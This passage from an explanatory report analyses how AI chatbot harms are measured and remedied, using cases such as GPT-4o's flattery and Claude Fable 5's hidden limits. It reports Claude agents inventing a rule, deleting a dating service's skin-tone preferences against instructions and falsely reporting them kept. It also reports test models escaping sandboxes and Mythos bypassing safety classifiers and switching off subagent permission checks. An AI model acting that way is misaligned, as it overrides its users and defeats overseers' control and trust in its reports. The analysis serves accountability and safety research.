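The rate varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of conversations about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

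The problem arose more often from Claude agreeing too eagerly with users' existing beliefs than from Claude inventing facts, which rarely caused it. Users then returned with more elaborate versions of those beliefs. This resembles the spiral that Chandra and colleagues simulated, but with real people.

The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had affected what users believed or did. In 0.048% of conversations (about 720 in the sample), a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% (about 270), a user seemed to have acted against their own values. Some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and immediately regretted it. Others ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of false beliefs that Claude had endorsed.

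These cases are much closer to a measure of harm than OpenAI's counts of people in distress. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since many people never return to tell a chatbot that its advice turned out badly. But classifier mistakes could inflate the figures. If the classifier wrongly found a false belief in just 1 of every 10,000 conversations, it would add about 150 cases to the 720. The study's narrow confidence intervals don't account for this because they cover only sampling error.

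The classifier was within one level of the human rating in over 95% of cases. This standard is easy to meet on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would fail it only on the "severe" ones. The screening step also missed just over a tenth of the conversations rated moderate or severe for distortion or for a related risk, such as the user's vulnerability. The researchers say that their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

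The rate of 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania measure different things. OpenAI counted users with apparent signs of either condition in a given week, while Sharma and colleagues classified conversations by their potential effect on the user. If everyone had ten conversations a week with the same risk in each, about 0.76% of users would have a severe one in any given week. The real share is probably lower because some people have many such conversations, but a study that examines each conversation separately can't show how much lower.

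### Rising rates and happy users

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

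The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But it continued gradually for months, which suggests the new models were not the only cause. A change in topics does not fully explain it either, since the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. Users may have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems.

The mix of rated conversations may also have changed. As Claude made fewer simple mistakes, people may have had less reason to rate ordinary conversations. If 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and people stop rating half of the other 950, the worrying share rises from 5% to 9.5%, although the number of worrying conversations stays the same.

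Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average only when the user showed signs of having acted against their values or accepted a judgement that was not their own, and these signs often included regret.

Preference models predict the responses people will like and help developers train chatbots. Sharma and colleagues also used one to choose among Claude's responses to 360 artificial prompts designed to bring out the problem. Choosing the highest-scoring responses neither reduced the problem nor made it much worse, so training with such a model may leave the problem in place.

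### Requests for poisons and biological weapons

A flaw that could help someone kill many people might matter even if it affected only a few conversations. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) describes a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, published in July, which reported that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. Some received instructions that a high-school student could follow, and experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of them "deadly accurate".

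According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, the *Journal* also reported that OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic responses after the release, but OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

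OpenAI had said in its GPT-5 system card that it was treating one version, gpt-5-thinking, as "High" risk in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The lower rating could therefore reflect better evidence or less caution, and The Decoder does not report OpenAI's reason. By August 2026 OpenAI was rating newer models "High", according to its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026).

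OpenAI told the *Journal* that most of the queries concerned poisons. It said it designs its models to decline harmful requests, tests them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It said it refers such queries to law enforcement when it considers them a credible danger. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) notes that no US federal law requires AI companies to report such queries.

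If 500 people made these requests, they were fewer than one in a million of ChatGPT's weekly users. This small share isn't reassuring, because a single success could be a disaster and the count includes only people OpenAI noticed. But many of them may have been curious, or checking whether ChatGPT would refuse. The *Journal* relied partly on unnamed current and former employees, so outsiders can't check how many of the answers would have worked.

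To estimate the harm, OpenAI would need to know how many people received usable instructions they could not easily have found elsewhere, and how many of those people tried to follow them. Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots. Banning an account may stop a person from getting more help, but it also prevents the company from seeing what that person does next. If nobody else investigates, a lack of known attacks is weak evidence that the requests were not serious.

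### Estimating the harm that nobody reports

Someone who still believes a delusion, or a customer who trusts a false report, sees no reason to complain, and someone who regrets a message may be too embarrassed to do so. Lawsuits, such as those over GPT-4o, cover only the cases that someone had the evidence and means to pursue.

A company can estimate how much it is missing by comparing two ways of finding cases, a method that epidemiologists call capture-recapture. Suppose a search of the logs identifies 400 people who came to harm, 50 people complain, and 10 people are in both groups. Complaints have then revealed 10 of the 400 cases in the logs, or 2.5%. If they reveal the same share of all cases, the total is

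400 × 50 / 10 = 2,000.

This calculation assumes that appearing in one group does not make a person more likely to appear in the other. But someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may be more likely both to say so in the chat and to complain. The overlap would then be too large and the estimate too low. The method also can't count people who would never appear in either group, such as those who never realise that the chatbot misled them.

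### What would have happened otherwise

Even a complete count of bad outcomes would include some that the chatbot did not cause, which is why a comparison matters. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* covers OpenAI's first report on teenage users, which found that in nearly half of the conversations where ChatGPT suggested a break, the teenager took one or ended the chat within five minutes. Some of those chats would have ended by then anyway. If 45% of similar conversations without a reminder ended just as soon, the reminders would have almost no effect, but if only 10% did, the effect would be large. OpenAI could measure this by withholding the reminder from a random group.

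A developer can also measure harm during a gradual release. If it chooses at random which users receive the new version first, those still using the old one form a control group. This is easier to defend than deliberately keeping people in crisis on a version the developer knows is worse, because a gradual release makes some users wait anyway.

Evidence from deployed systems can conflict with test results, as OpenAI's August 2026 update shows. In simulated conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the model it was replacing. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance in online experiments with the new model. It released the model and said it would investigate the difference.

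An experiment with real users deserves more weight than a simulation, provided it is large enough. If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts and 5% of the replies to them are poor, a company needs about 8,000 such messages for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6%. It would have to run each version on about 16 million messages to collect that many. ChatGPT has enough users to supply them quickly, but a small developer's product might not.

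The experiment would still measure replies rather than harm. To measure harm, the company could ask both groups for permission to contact them again, then find out weeks later whether they had, for example, needed emergency care or lost contact with friends. The number of people harmed by the change would be

number of users × (rate with new version − rate with old version).

If 3% of 100,000 people given the new version had a crisis within a month, compared with 2% of those who kept the old one, the new version would account for about 1,000 of the 3,000 crises. The people worst affected may be the least likely to answer a survey, so the company would also need to check whether those who dropped out differed from those who stayed.

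Measuring harm common to two versions of a chatbot requires a group that uses neither, as in the experiment where people stopped using AI for two weeks, because comparing the versions shows only how they differ. Sharma and colleagues also recommend randomised trials, interviews with users, and studies that follow people over many conversations.

### Privacy and outside access

Following people in this way conflicts with protecting their privacy. Anthropic's study used Clio, a tool in which AI models classify conversations and summarise groups of them so that researchers do not have to read private chats. But some summaries were inaccurate, and the researchers could not follow a person from one conversation to the next. A company could ask volunteers to share their full conversation history, though people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

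Outside researchers have even less data. Mills Rodrigo blames much of the lack of knowledge about chatbots and mental health on deliberate secrecy by the companies. Surveys can provide some of the missing information. In one panel of more than 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, 13.1% had asked generative AI for mental-health advice. But a survey can't reliably show what the chatbot replied.

Sharma and colleagues published the instructions they gave their classifier, so other companies could apply them to their own chatbots. An outside researcher could also write the instructions, have a company run them on its records, and receive only the totals. The researcher would need to check the results against a sample of conversations from users who had given permission, because otherwise the company could control what counted as a failure.

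Without this access, outsiders have to create their own accounts. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, set up more than a dozen to test the teenage version of ChatGPT. It found that ChatGPT often alerted parents late, or not at all, when the accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media said it had linked some accounts to a parent's account long enough for the controls to be active, and still received no timely alerts. OpenAI's records of real alerts could show how often they arrive late.

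## Cases in which chatbots and agents were kept, changed or withdrawn

OpenAI and Anthropic have several times had to decide in public what to do about a model that users or staff had criticized. Outsiders can follow at least part of what the company knew and did in four of these cases: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5, complaints that Claude was sabotaging customers' work, and OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

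The four cases are a biased sample, because flaws make the news when people sue, protest or leak information. Suppose developers tolerate 1,000 flaws a year and 50 turn out to be serious. If journalists report half of the serious ones and 1 in 100 of the others, readers will see 25 serious flaws and about 10 minor ones. They would conclude that over 70% of tolerated flaws are serious, when the true share is 5%. The cases therefore can't show how often developers judge flaws correctly. But a single case can disprove a general rule, such as the rule that a model is safe to release if it does well in trials with users.

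### GPT-4o: an update that tested well

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it became one of the company's most popular models but was unusually prone to flattery. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers, asked which they preferred, and trained updates to the model on their choices.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that had done well in its tests and in A/B trials, in which some users get a new version while others keep the old one. A few expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. Users were soon trying to provoke flattery with absurd questions. One asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most moral people who had ever lived, and ChatGPT replied that they might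 be closer to that than they realised. OpenAI began to roll back the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained the error in a post on 2 May. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed this had weakened the reward that limited flattery. It admitted it should have paid closer attention to the testers and said it would treat such problems as reasons to block a release.

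The *New York Times* later gave a harsher account. According to The Decoder's summary, an internal team warned that a planned update was sycophantic, but managers overrode the warning because they prioritised engagement, measured by how often people came back each day and week. The two accounts differ on whether OpenAI misread the evidence or put growth ahead of it. In both, the company acted on favourable numbers despite a warning from its own staff.

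No one could have detected this flaw from the numbers. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred flattering replies, so flattery will tend to look like an improvement in a trial that measures approval or repeat visits, and a larger trial will only make the mistaken result look more certain.

OpenAI's rollback removed the most obviously flattering version within days, but the version it restored still flattered people, though less.

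### GPT-4o withdrawn, restored and retired

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, after reports that some users had suffered psychotic episodes. Users objected so strongly that the company quickly restored the old model for paying subscribers. In October, chief executive Sam Altman said that some users loved GPT-4o but that it had harmed others. He promised to keep it available to paying adults.

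OpenAI already had evidence that its newer model was safer. In the clinicians' comparison it published that month, GPT-4o gave about twice as many undesirable responses about suicide and self-harm as the newer model. OpenAI could argue that adults had chosen GPT-4o knowingly and that losing it might hurt them. But the subscription fee was a poor safeguard, because it reduced the number of people exposed without limiting access to those at low risk. The people who demanded the model's return were probably among the most attached to it.

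OpenAI announced in late January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. Its official reason was declining use, as only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose the model each day. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI officials had also said in meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move people to safer models.

ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users that month, and 0.1% of 900 million is 900,000 people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If the 900,000 resembled ChatGPT users in general, that would be about 1,350 people a week. The figure may have been higher if people in distress were more likely to stay with GPT-4o. Declining use makes a model easier to retire, because fewer people lose it, but does not make it safer for the people who still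 use it.

Shortly before the retirement, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered mental breakdowns, and in at least one case had killed someone else. These are allegations, and the judge did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused the harm. The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model for much of the period, so it would appear in many cases even if it was no worse than its rivals. Direct comparisons of models are more informative, and The Decoder reports that they also found GPT-4o particularly prone to flattery.

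Other users said the model had helped them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the *Journal* that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, feared that its removal could lead to suicides. More than 20,000 people signed petitions over the retirement.

To decide whether to retire GPT-4o, OpenAI needed a comparison with the model people would use instead and an estimate of how much the change itself would hurt them. OpenAI could not get these from the petitions and lawsuits, because another model might also have talked Estrella out of suicide, and some of the people in the lawsuits might have come to harm without a chatbot. Retiring GPT-4o for randomly chosen groups of users a few weeks apart would have given OpenAI some evidence on both questions.

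OpenAI made all these decisions itself, though it reversed one in August because users protested. The model remained available for more than nine months after the April rollback, except for a short break that summer.

### Claude Fable 5: limits that users could not see

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards against several kinds of misuse. If a user asked for help with dangerous biology or computer hacking, a classifier would visibly hand the request to a weaker model. Fable 5 would still answer requests for help with building frontier AI models, but Anthropic would make those answers less effective without telling the user.

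According to a system card passage reproduced on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2026), Anthropic planned to limit the model by altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or making small changes to its weights through extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic intended this behaviour and disclosed it at release, so it falls outside Cattell and colleagues' definition of a flaw. It is still a useful test of materiality because Anthropic cited the small share of traffic affected as a reason for most users not to worry.

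Anthropic had a safety reason for the limits. In the revised system card, it expressed concern that Claude could help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards, though it was unsure how severe the risk was. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected some to ignore the ban.

### Whether 0.03% is small

An average over all traffic can hide a large effect on a few customers. Anthropic's two percentages don't show what share of the affected organisations' requests it weakened. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, they would account for less than 0.1% of the total, and Anthropic would have weakened at least 30% of their requests. If they were heavy users who together sent 3% of all traffic, it would have weakened 1% of their requests.

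Customers also had no way to tell whether they were affected. If 5% of Fable 5's answers are poor for ordinary reasons, and every answer that Anthropic weakens is also poor, the hidden limits would cause only about 0.6% of the poor answers across all traffic. In an organisation where Anthropic weakened the answers to 30% of requests, they would cause about 90%. An engineer who received a poor answer could not tell which case applied, and might waste days on an approach that a full-strength model would have rejected.

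The hidden limits could also have misled people who never used Claude for their own projects. Will Brown, research lead at the AI start-up Prime Intellect, told Wired that the limits could have hindered firms that test models for safety and reliability (*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). If a tester's requests had triggered the limits, the tester would have published results for a weaker model than the one other customers were using.

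In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that users' doubts about the limits did more damage than the limits themselves. He reasoned that if perhaps half of all organisations worry over 3% of their queries, the policy affects far more work than the 0.03% of traffic it changes. He thought that visibly switching users to a weaker model would be less disruptive, even if it happened ten times as often.

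The reaction to Fable 5's other safeguards gives some support to this view. Mowshowitz estimated that roughly 5% of ordinary queries triggered one or more of the safeguards, over 150 times Anthropic's figure for the hidden limits. People complained about the visible interruptions too, but Anthropic reversed its policy only on the hidden limits. Users who can see that a safeguard has blocked them can rephrase the request or use another product.

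### Anthropic's reversal

Researchers and developers began to protest within hours of the release. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. On 10 June, a day after the release, Anthropic said it would make the limits visible. A spokesperson apologised and said the company had made "the wrong tradeoff".

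In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request now goes to the latest Claude Opus model, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect to the model through their own software get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up another model to handle flagged requests.

Anthropic warned that the remedy might cause its classifiers to block more harmless requests while it refined the system. Mowshowitz explains that visible limits could make this worse because someone trying to evade them can test different wordings until one gets through, so the developer has to block a wider range of requests. Hidden limits can be narrower because users can't tell when they have triggered them. Anthropic chose the version that would affect the fewest requests, but its estimate of impact left out the effect on everyone else's trust.

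Hidden interventions can also fail without anyone outside the company noticing. Anthropic disclosed in the revised card that early prototypes of the limits had caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning. It said the version it launched had not increased the signs of distress that accompanied those failures. If a similar fault had remained in the launched version, customers would have seen only poor answers and had no way to trace them to the cause.

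The direct harm over two days was probably small. The protest was mainly a response to Anthropic's disclosure, since users could not see the effect of the hidden limits. Futurism quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that the model's filters were already catching the firm's work on running AI models efficiently, but this doesn't show how often the hidden limits were involved. If Anthropic had not disclosed the limits, it might have received almost no complaints and taken that as evidence that they were harmless.

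Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June after a US government export-control directive. Customers therefore had hardly any time to use the model with the visible limits, so comparing their work before and after the change would reveal little about its effect.

### Claims that Claude was sabotaging work

In late November 2026, developers began posting that Claude was quietly damaging their projects. Pietro Schirano, a start-up founder who has worked with Anthropic, said Claude models tried to sabotage AI research at every stage. A developer known as Astropulse said Claude had ignored his instructions and spoiled an image model he was training. Other complaints involved games, privacy rules and a dating service.

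Freedom Bunker describes the most detailed complaint, from Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating service Keeper. An engineer had asked Claude to test all the preferences that members had stated about a partner's looks, including skin tone. Kozloski published a timeline of what followed, based on work logs, chat messages and code history:

- On 20 October, Keeper's head of machine learning said to keep every preference unless it made the predictions less accurate. Claude agreed, but within two hours its helper agents had marked ethnicity and skin tone as traits to leave out.
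- On 22 October, Claude told the engineer that skin-tone preferences would stay. Hours later, a reviewing agent said a human should decide, but the agent that was fixing the code deleted them.
- On 19 November, Claude drafted a message saying that every preference was included.
- On 20 November, another agent applied the rule about skin tone to a new task.

Keeper says about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. In nearly a quarter of these cases, the code also deleted an unrelated preference, such as eye colour, because the member had mentioned it alongside skin tone. If both figures are right, that is about 1.6% of all members who had described the looks they wanted. The logs also record that one in seven sampled members had no usable preferences about looks, but this may include people who never stated any. These are a customer's own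 figures, and no independent audit has confirmed them.

Kozloski called the change silent. Crémieux, one of two people he invited to check the logs, disagreed because Claude had told the engineer that the fix dropped the preferences and had noted this in one line of the summary sent for code review. Kozloski replied that his company produces about a million lines of code a week and that only an automated reviewer had read all of this code.

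Both descriptions could be accurate. An agent can disclose a change in one message and contradict itself in another, and a busy team may read only the second. If Keeper's account of the November message is right, it was the same kind of false report as the hypothetical coding assistant's. The error also compounded because later agents followed one agent's decision as a rule. Reasonable objections to a dating service that sorts partners by skin tone don't justify telling the customer that the preferences are still there.

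Some of the other complaints are weaker. Youssof Al Toukhi, a game developer, said Claude had written 58 unwanted policies into his game and broken advertising data for 60% of its test players. But a screenshot from his own audit attributed only about 40 of the 58 policies to AI agents, and the rest to colleagues or to defaults that nobody had built.

### Anthropic's explanation

Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team replied on social media on 27 November that Anthropic had not trained Claude to sabotage work. He blamed much of the behaviour on "overcaution", in which Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself during long-running tasks". RBC-Ukraine, citing TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic had seen the same problem in Claude Opus 5.5 and in its own work. Anthropic therefore knew of the flaw by its own account, but Arbus did not say how often it occurred, how much damage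 it did or when Anthropic had first noticed it.

The dispute was hard to settle partly because Anthropic had limited its newest model in another way. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes the launch post for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic said it had held back some skills during training that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models, leaving the new models about as good at them as Opus 5.5. Anthropic also said that it did not alter these skills while serving customers, and that the model would visibly hand a few sensitive topics to Opus 5.

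A customer whose AI research goes badly could therefore be seeing the announced limits, overcaution or an ordinary mistake. Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, adds early stopping, which Anthropic had measured in Mythos 5.2 before release. The limits introduced with version 5.2 can't explain Keeper's complaint if the company is right that Opus 5.5 helped write the code, because Anthropic says it did not apply those training changes to Opus 5.5. Overcaution fits better, since the agents had invented a rule and followed it.

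The June episode made the accusation of hidden limits more believable, because Anthropic had already secretly weakened a model's answers once. But it had disclosed that policy at release, whereas in its November launch post it explicitly denied doing anything similar. Breunig, who calls the June policy a terrible decision, still considered the claim of deliberate sabotage unsubstantiated, because he had seen screenshots and second-hand accounts but no complete records or repeatable experiments.

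### Why an apology says little about motive

Several users asked Claude why it had damaged their work and took its apology as a confession. When one user pressed it about Keeper, Claude replied that the change was sabotage and that it could not confirm or rule out a motive.

Breunig points out that a model will almost always apologise to an angry user, even after making a good choice. An apology is evidence of sabotage rather than an honest mistake only if it is more likely after sabotage. If Claude apologised 95% of the time in both cases, an apology would leave the odds between them unchanged.

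A model also has no reliable record of why it produced an earlier output. It writes an explanation from the conversation, including the user's accusation, and a helper agent that the model never observed may have made the decision. The explanation can still be useful if it points to something that can be checked, such as an instruction hundreds of lines earlier that the user had forgotten. A denial would be no better evidence than a confession, so Anthropic could not rule out a fault in Claude by asking it either.

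Asking a different model has a similar weakness when the question suggests the answer. Kozloski asked Gemini 4 Neon, a Google model, whether Claude had sabotaged Keeper's code. Another developer told Gemini to look for arbitrary blocks and "nonsense" that Claude Opus had added. If 1 in 100 projects contained sabotage, and an auditor given such a prompt reported it in 80% of those projects but also in 40% of innocent ones, only about 2% of its accusations would be correct. A fairer audit would mix in code by other models and by people, hide who wrote it, and use neutral instructions. How often the auditor accused innocent code would then show how much to trust its other accusations.

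Astropulse compared two image models. The one Claude had helped build still produced broken pictures after 24,000 training steps, while the one built with Neon produced clean pictures after 4,000. Arbus replied that this was not a side-by-side comparison, because the Neon session had started from Claude's work. A fair test would give Claude and Neon the same starting files and instructions and repeat the task several times, since a single run of either could go unusually well or badly.

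### Models left in service

Arbus asked Astropulse for his session IDs and offered Schirano a call. Anthropic kept the models in service. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, a Vietnamese news report on the dispute, describes the same weekend posts as Anthropic's response and gives no measured failure rate. Guillaume Verdon, a technology founder, asked for outside audits.

Anthropic's denial addresses the alleged motive but gives little information about impact. Keeper's members lost the same preferences whether an agent was hostile, overcautious or confused. Motive still helps predict future harm, because a model trained to obstruct competitors would fail most in their projects and hide the failures, while an overcautious one could fail in any long task. Anthropic reported seeing overcaution in its own work, which suggests the second pattern. The company therefore has records of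 real work in which it could count the failures.

The case for keeping the models available was reasonable. Breunig had seen similar unrequested changes from GPT and GLM models, so customers who switched might not escape the problem. He largely fixed it in his own experiments by giving Claude written instructions to change one thing at a time. But he knew the problem was there and had the skill to diagnose it. Keeper didn't discover that the agent had deleted its preferences until about five weeks later, and only because its chief executive had read other people's complaints and ordered an audit.

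### GPT-6.1 Astra: a model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it reported its work to users (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The second failing resembles the coding assistant's. OpenAI treated it as one of the reasons to withhold a flagship model, which suggests that false reports are more than an annoyance.

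Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but OpenAI left customers with the older ones. Anthropic faced a similar choice in November and released Mythos 5.2, which stopped early more often than its predecessor but stayed inside its sandbox far more reliably. Both companies accepted unfinished work as a lesser fault than going out of scope.

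OpenAI made this decision itself, and the statement CBS News quotes gives no failure rate or threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. The decision is some evidence that the company was concerned, because OpenAI gave up a release it could have sold.

### Whether OpenAI applied the same bar to older models

In the quoted statement, Jain did not compare GPT-6.1 Astra with the models already in service on scope or honest reporting. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 knowing that it overclaimed success, so misreporting alone had not been enough to block a release. GPT-6.1 Astra may have misreported more often or more seriously, or OpenAI may have raised its standard since then.

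If GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than the existing models, OpenAI could withhold it and keep the others without contradiction. If it was better but still failed OpenAI's standard, the decision is harder to defend, because OpenAI would be enforcing that standard only on the model not yet in use. Suppose the current model exceeds its authority in 4 of every 10,000 tasks, the new one does so in 3, and the standard allows 2. At 10 million tasks a day, keeping the current model would cause 1,000 more violations a day than replacing it with the new one.

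Being stricter with a new model is defensible for two reasons. Customers have not yet built anything on it, so withholding it disrupts less work than withdrawing an older one. A more persistent model may also do more damage each time it exceeds its authority, so fewer violations could still mean more harm. OpenAI would need to compare how severe the violations are as well as how many there are. Neither reason exempts the older model from review, because customers use it every day.

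A model kept from the public can still affect outsiders. CBS News reports that, over the summer, two models OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's customers were not using either model.

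## Evidence that a remedy has worked

OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra without taking anything away from its customers. Once a model is in service, the developer has to repair or restrict something people already depend on, and the first remedy may not fully work. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software fix, and the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025 still flattered its users.

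### From a warning to a shutdown

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early systematic account of a developer's options. It draws on how computer-security teams respond to incidents, and groups the options into restrictions on users, limits on the amount of use, restrictions on capabilities or features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. The table lists these roughly in order of strength, adds warnings and rollback, and lists retraining separately. The times in the table are rough estimates.

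| Response | What it can fix | Speed and cost to users | What would show that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Harm that an informed user can avoid | Hours; users do the extra checking | Users catch more planted errors |
| Blocking users or capping use | Misuse by a few people, or the scale of a harm | Hours; some people lose access | Harmful use falls and doesn't return under new accounts |
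| Filters and feature limits | Outputs or actions a program can recognise | Hours to weeks; some harmless requests fail | Fewer harmful outputs get through, with few false alarms |
| Bans on high-stakes uses | Severe harm in known settings | Days to weeks; those customers lose the tool | Audits find that the banned uses have stopped |
| Retraining | The tendency itself | Weeks to months; other behaviour may change | Fewer failures on unseen cases and in real use |
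| Rollback | Flaws that the latest version introduced | Hours to days; users lose improvements | The failure rate returns to the older version's level |
| Shutdown | Further harm from copies the developer runs | Minutes to hours; everyone loses the service | The model gets no traffic, and its substitutes do less harm |

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which limits the damage, from remediation, which removes the cause. If someone is using a model to design a dangerous pathogen, disabling the account may contain the incident, but not if the design is already circulating. Changing the model so that it won't help anyone else do the same takes longer, and the developer has to check that the change has not caused new faults. The developer can quickly impose a restriction first and lift it once the repair has passed its tests.

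Shutting down a model does more harm as more customers build on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for many other products to rely on it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be more hesitant to withdraw widely used models, and note that in some industries an abrupt shutdown could cause deaths. They recommend arranging a fallback with safety-critical customers beforehand, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

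Their paper is about catastrophic risks and uses invented examples. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) included the same five groups as one layer of a broader defence, and added that they depend on thresholds and continuous logging. The 2026 proposals by Srivastava and Shelby, which include approvals that expire and fallbacks that firms rehearse, are closer to everyday faults. All of these are procedures, so evidence that a remedy works has to come from actual repairs.

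### Three versions of Claude Mythos in a sandbox

In Anthropic's weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1. Help Net Security reports 39% for the version before that, Mythos 5. Chance can't explain a drop this large, since with 1,800 independent scenarios the 95% range for Mythos 5.2 is only about 2.4% to 4%.

Mythos 5.2's outputs also expressed more suspicion of being tested, so test awareness could explain part of the fall. A rough calculation suggests that this part is small. If test awareness was as common in the sandbox as in Anthropic's behavioural tests (35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2) and always prevented a breakout, then Mythos 5.1 broke out in about 32% of the scenarios where it did not suspect a test (21% divided by 0.65). At the same rate, Mythos 5.2 would have broken out in about 18% of all scenarios,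 but it did so in only 3.1%.

Mythos 5.2 would have had to be suspicious in about 90% of scenarios for suspicion alone to produce 3.1%. That is conceivable, because most of the tasks had no legitimate solution, which might have revealed that they were tests.

Records of real work would help to show whether a remedy has worked. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The model also started subagents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task.

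The violation rate in the sandbox was over 2,000 times the rate in use, partly because the tests gave the model a reason to break out and ordinary work rarely does. The two measures also cover somewhat different behaviour. The fall from 21% to 3.1% in the sandbox is therefore not enough to determine how many violations the new version prevents in use.

Anthropic could find out by counting the same violations in staff use of Mythos 5.2. If the rate was 0.01% with Mythos 5.1 and fell with Mythos 5.2 by the same proportion as in the sandbox, about 125,000 monitored completions of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

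### Ten faults and automated researchers

A study partly from Anthropic tested repairs with a wider range of checks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train ten faults out of small open models (2 to 7 billion parameters). The faults included flattery, deception and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

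Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and wrote up a proposed training method before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests of the fault.

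The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

For example, a model that goes from 60% to 90% honest answers closes 75% of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't win by doing very well on one test and ignoring the others.

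Chen and colleagues then tested the methods on material the agents had not seen, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. They also ran Petri audits, in which one AI system invents situations and converses with the model to provoke the fault, and a judge scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The repaired models did better in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

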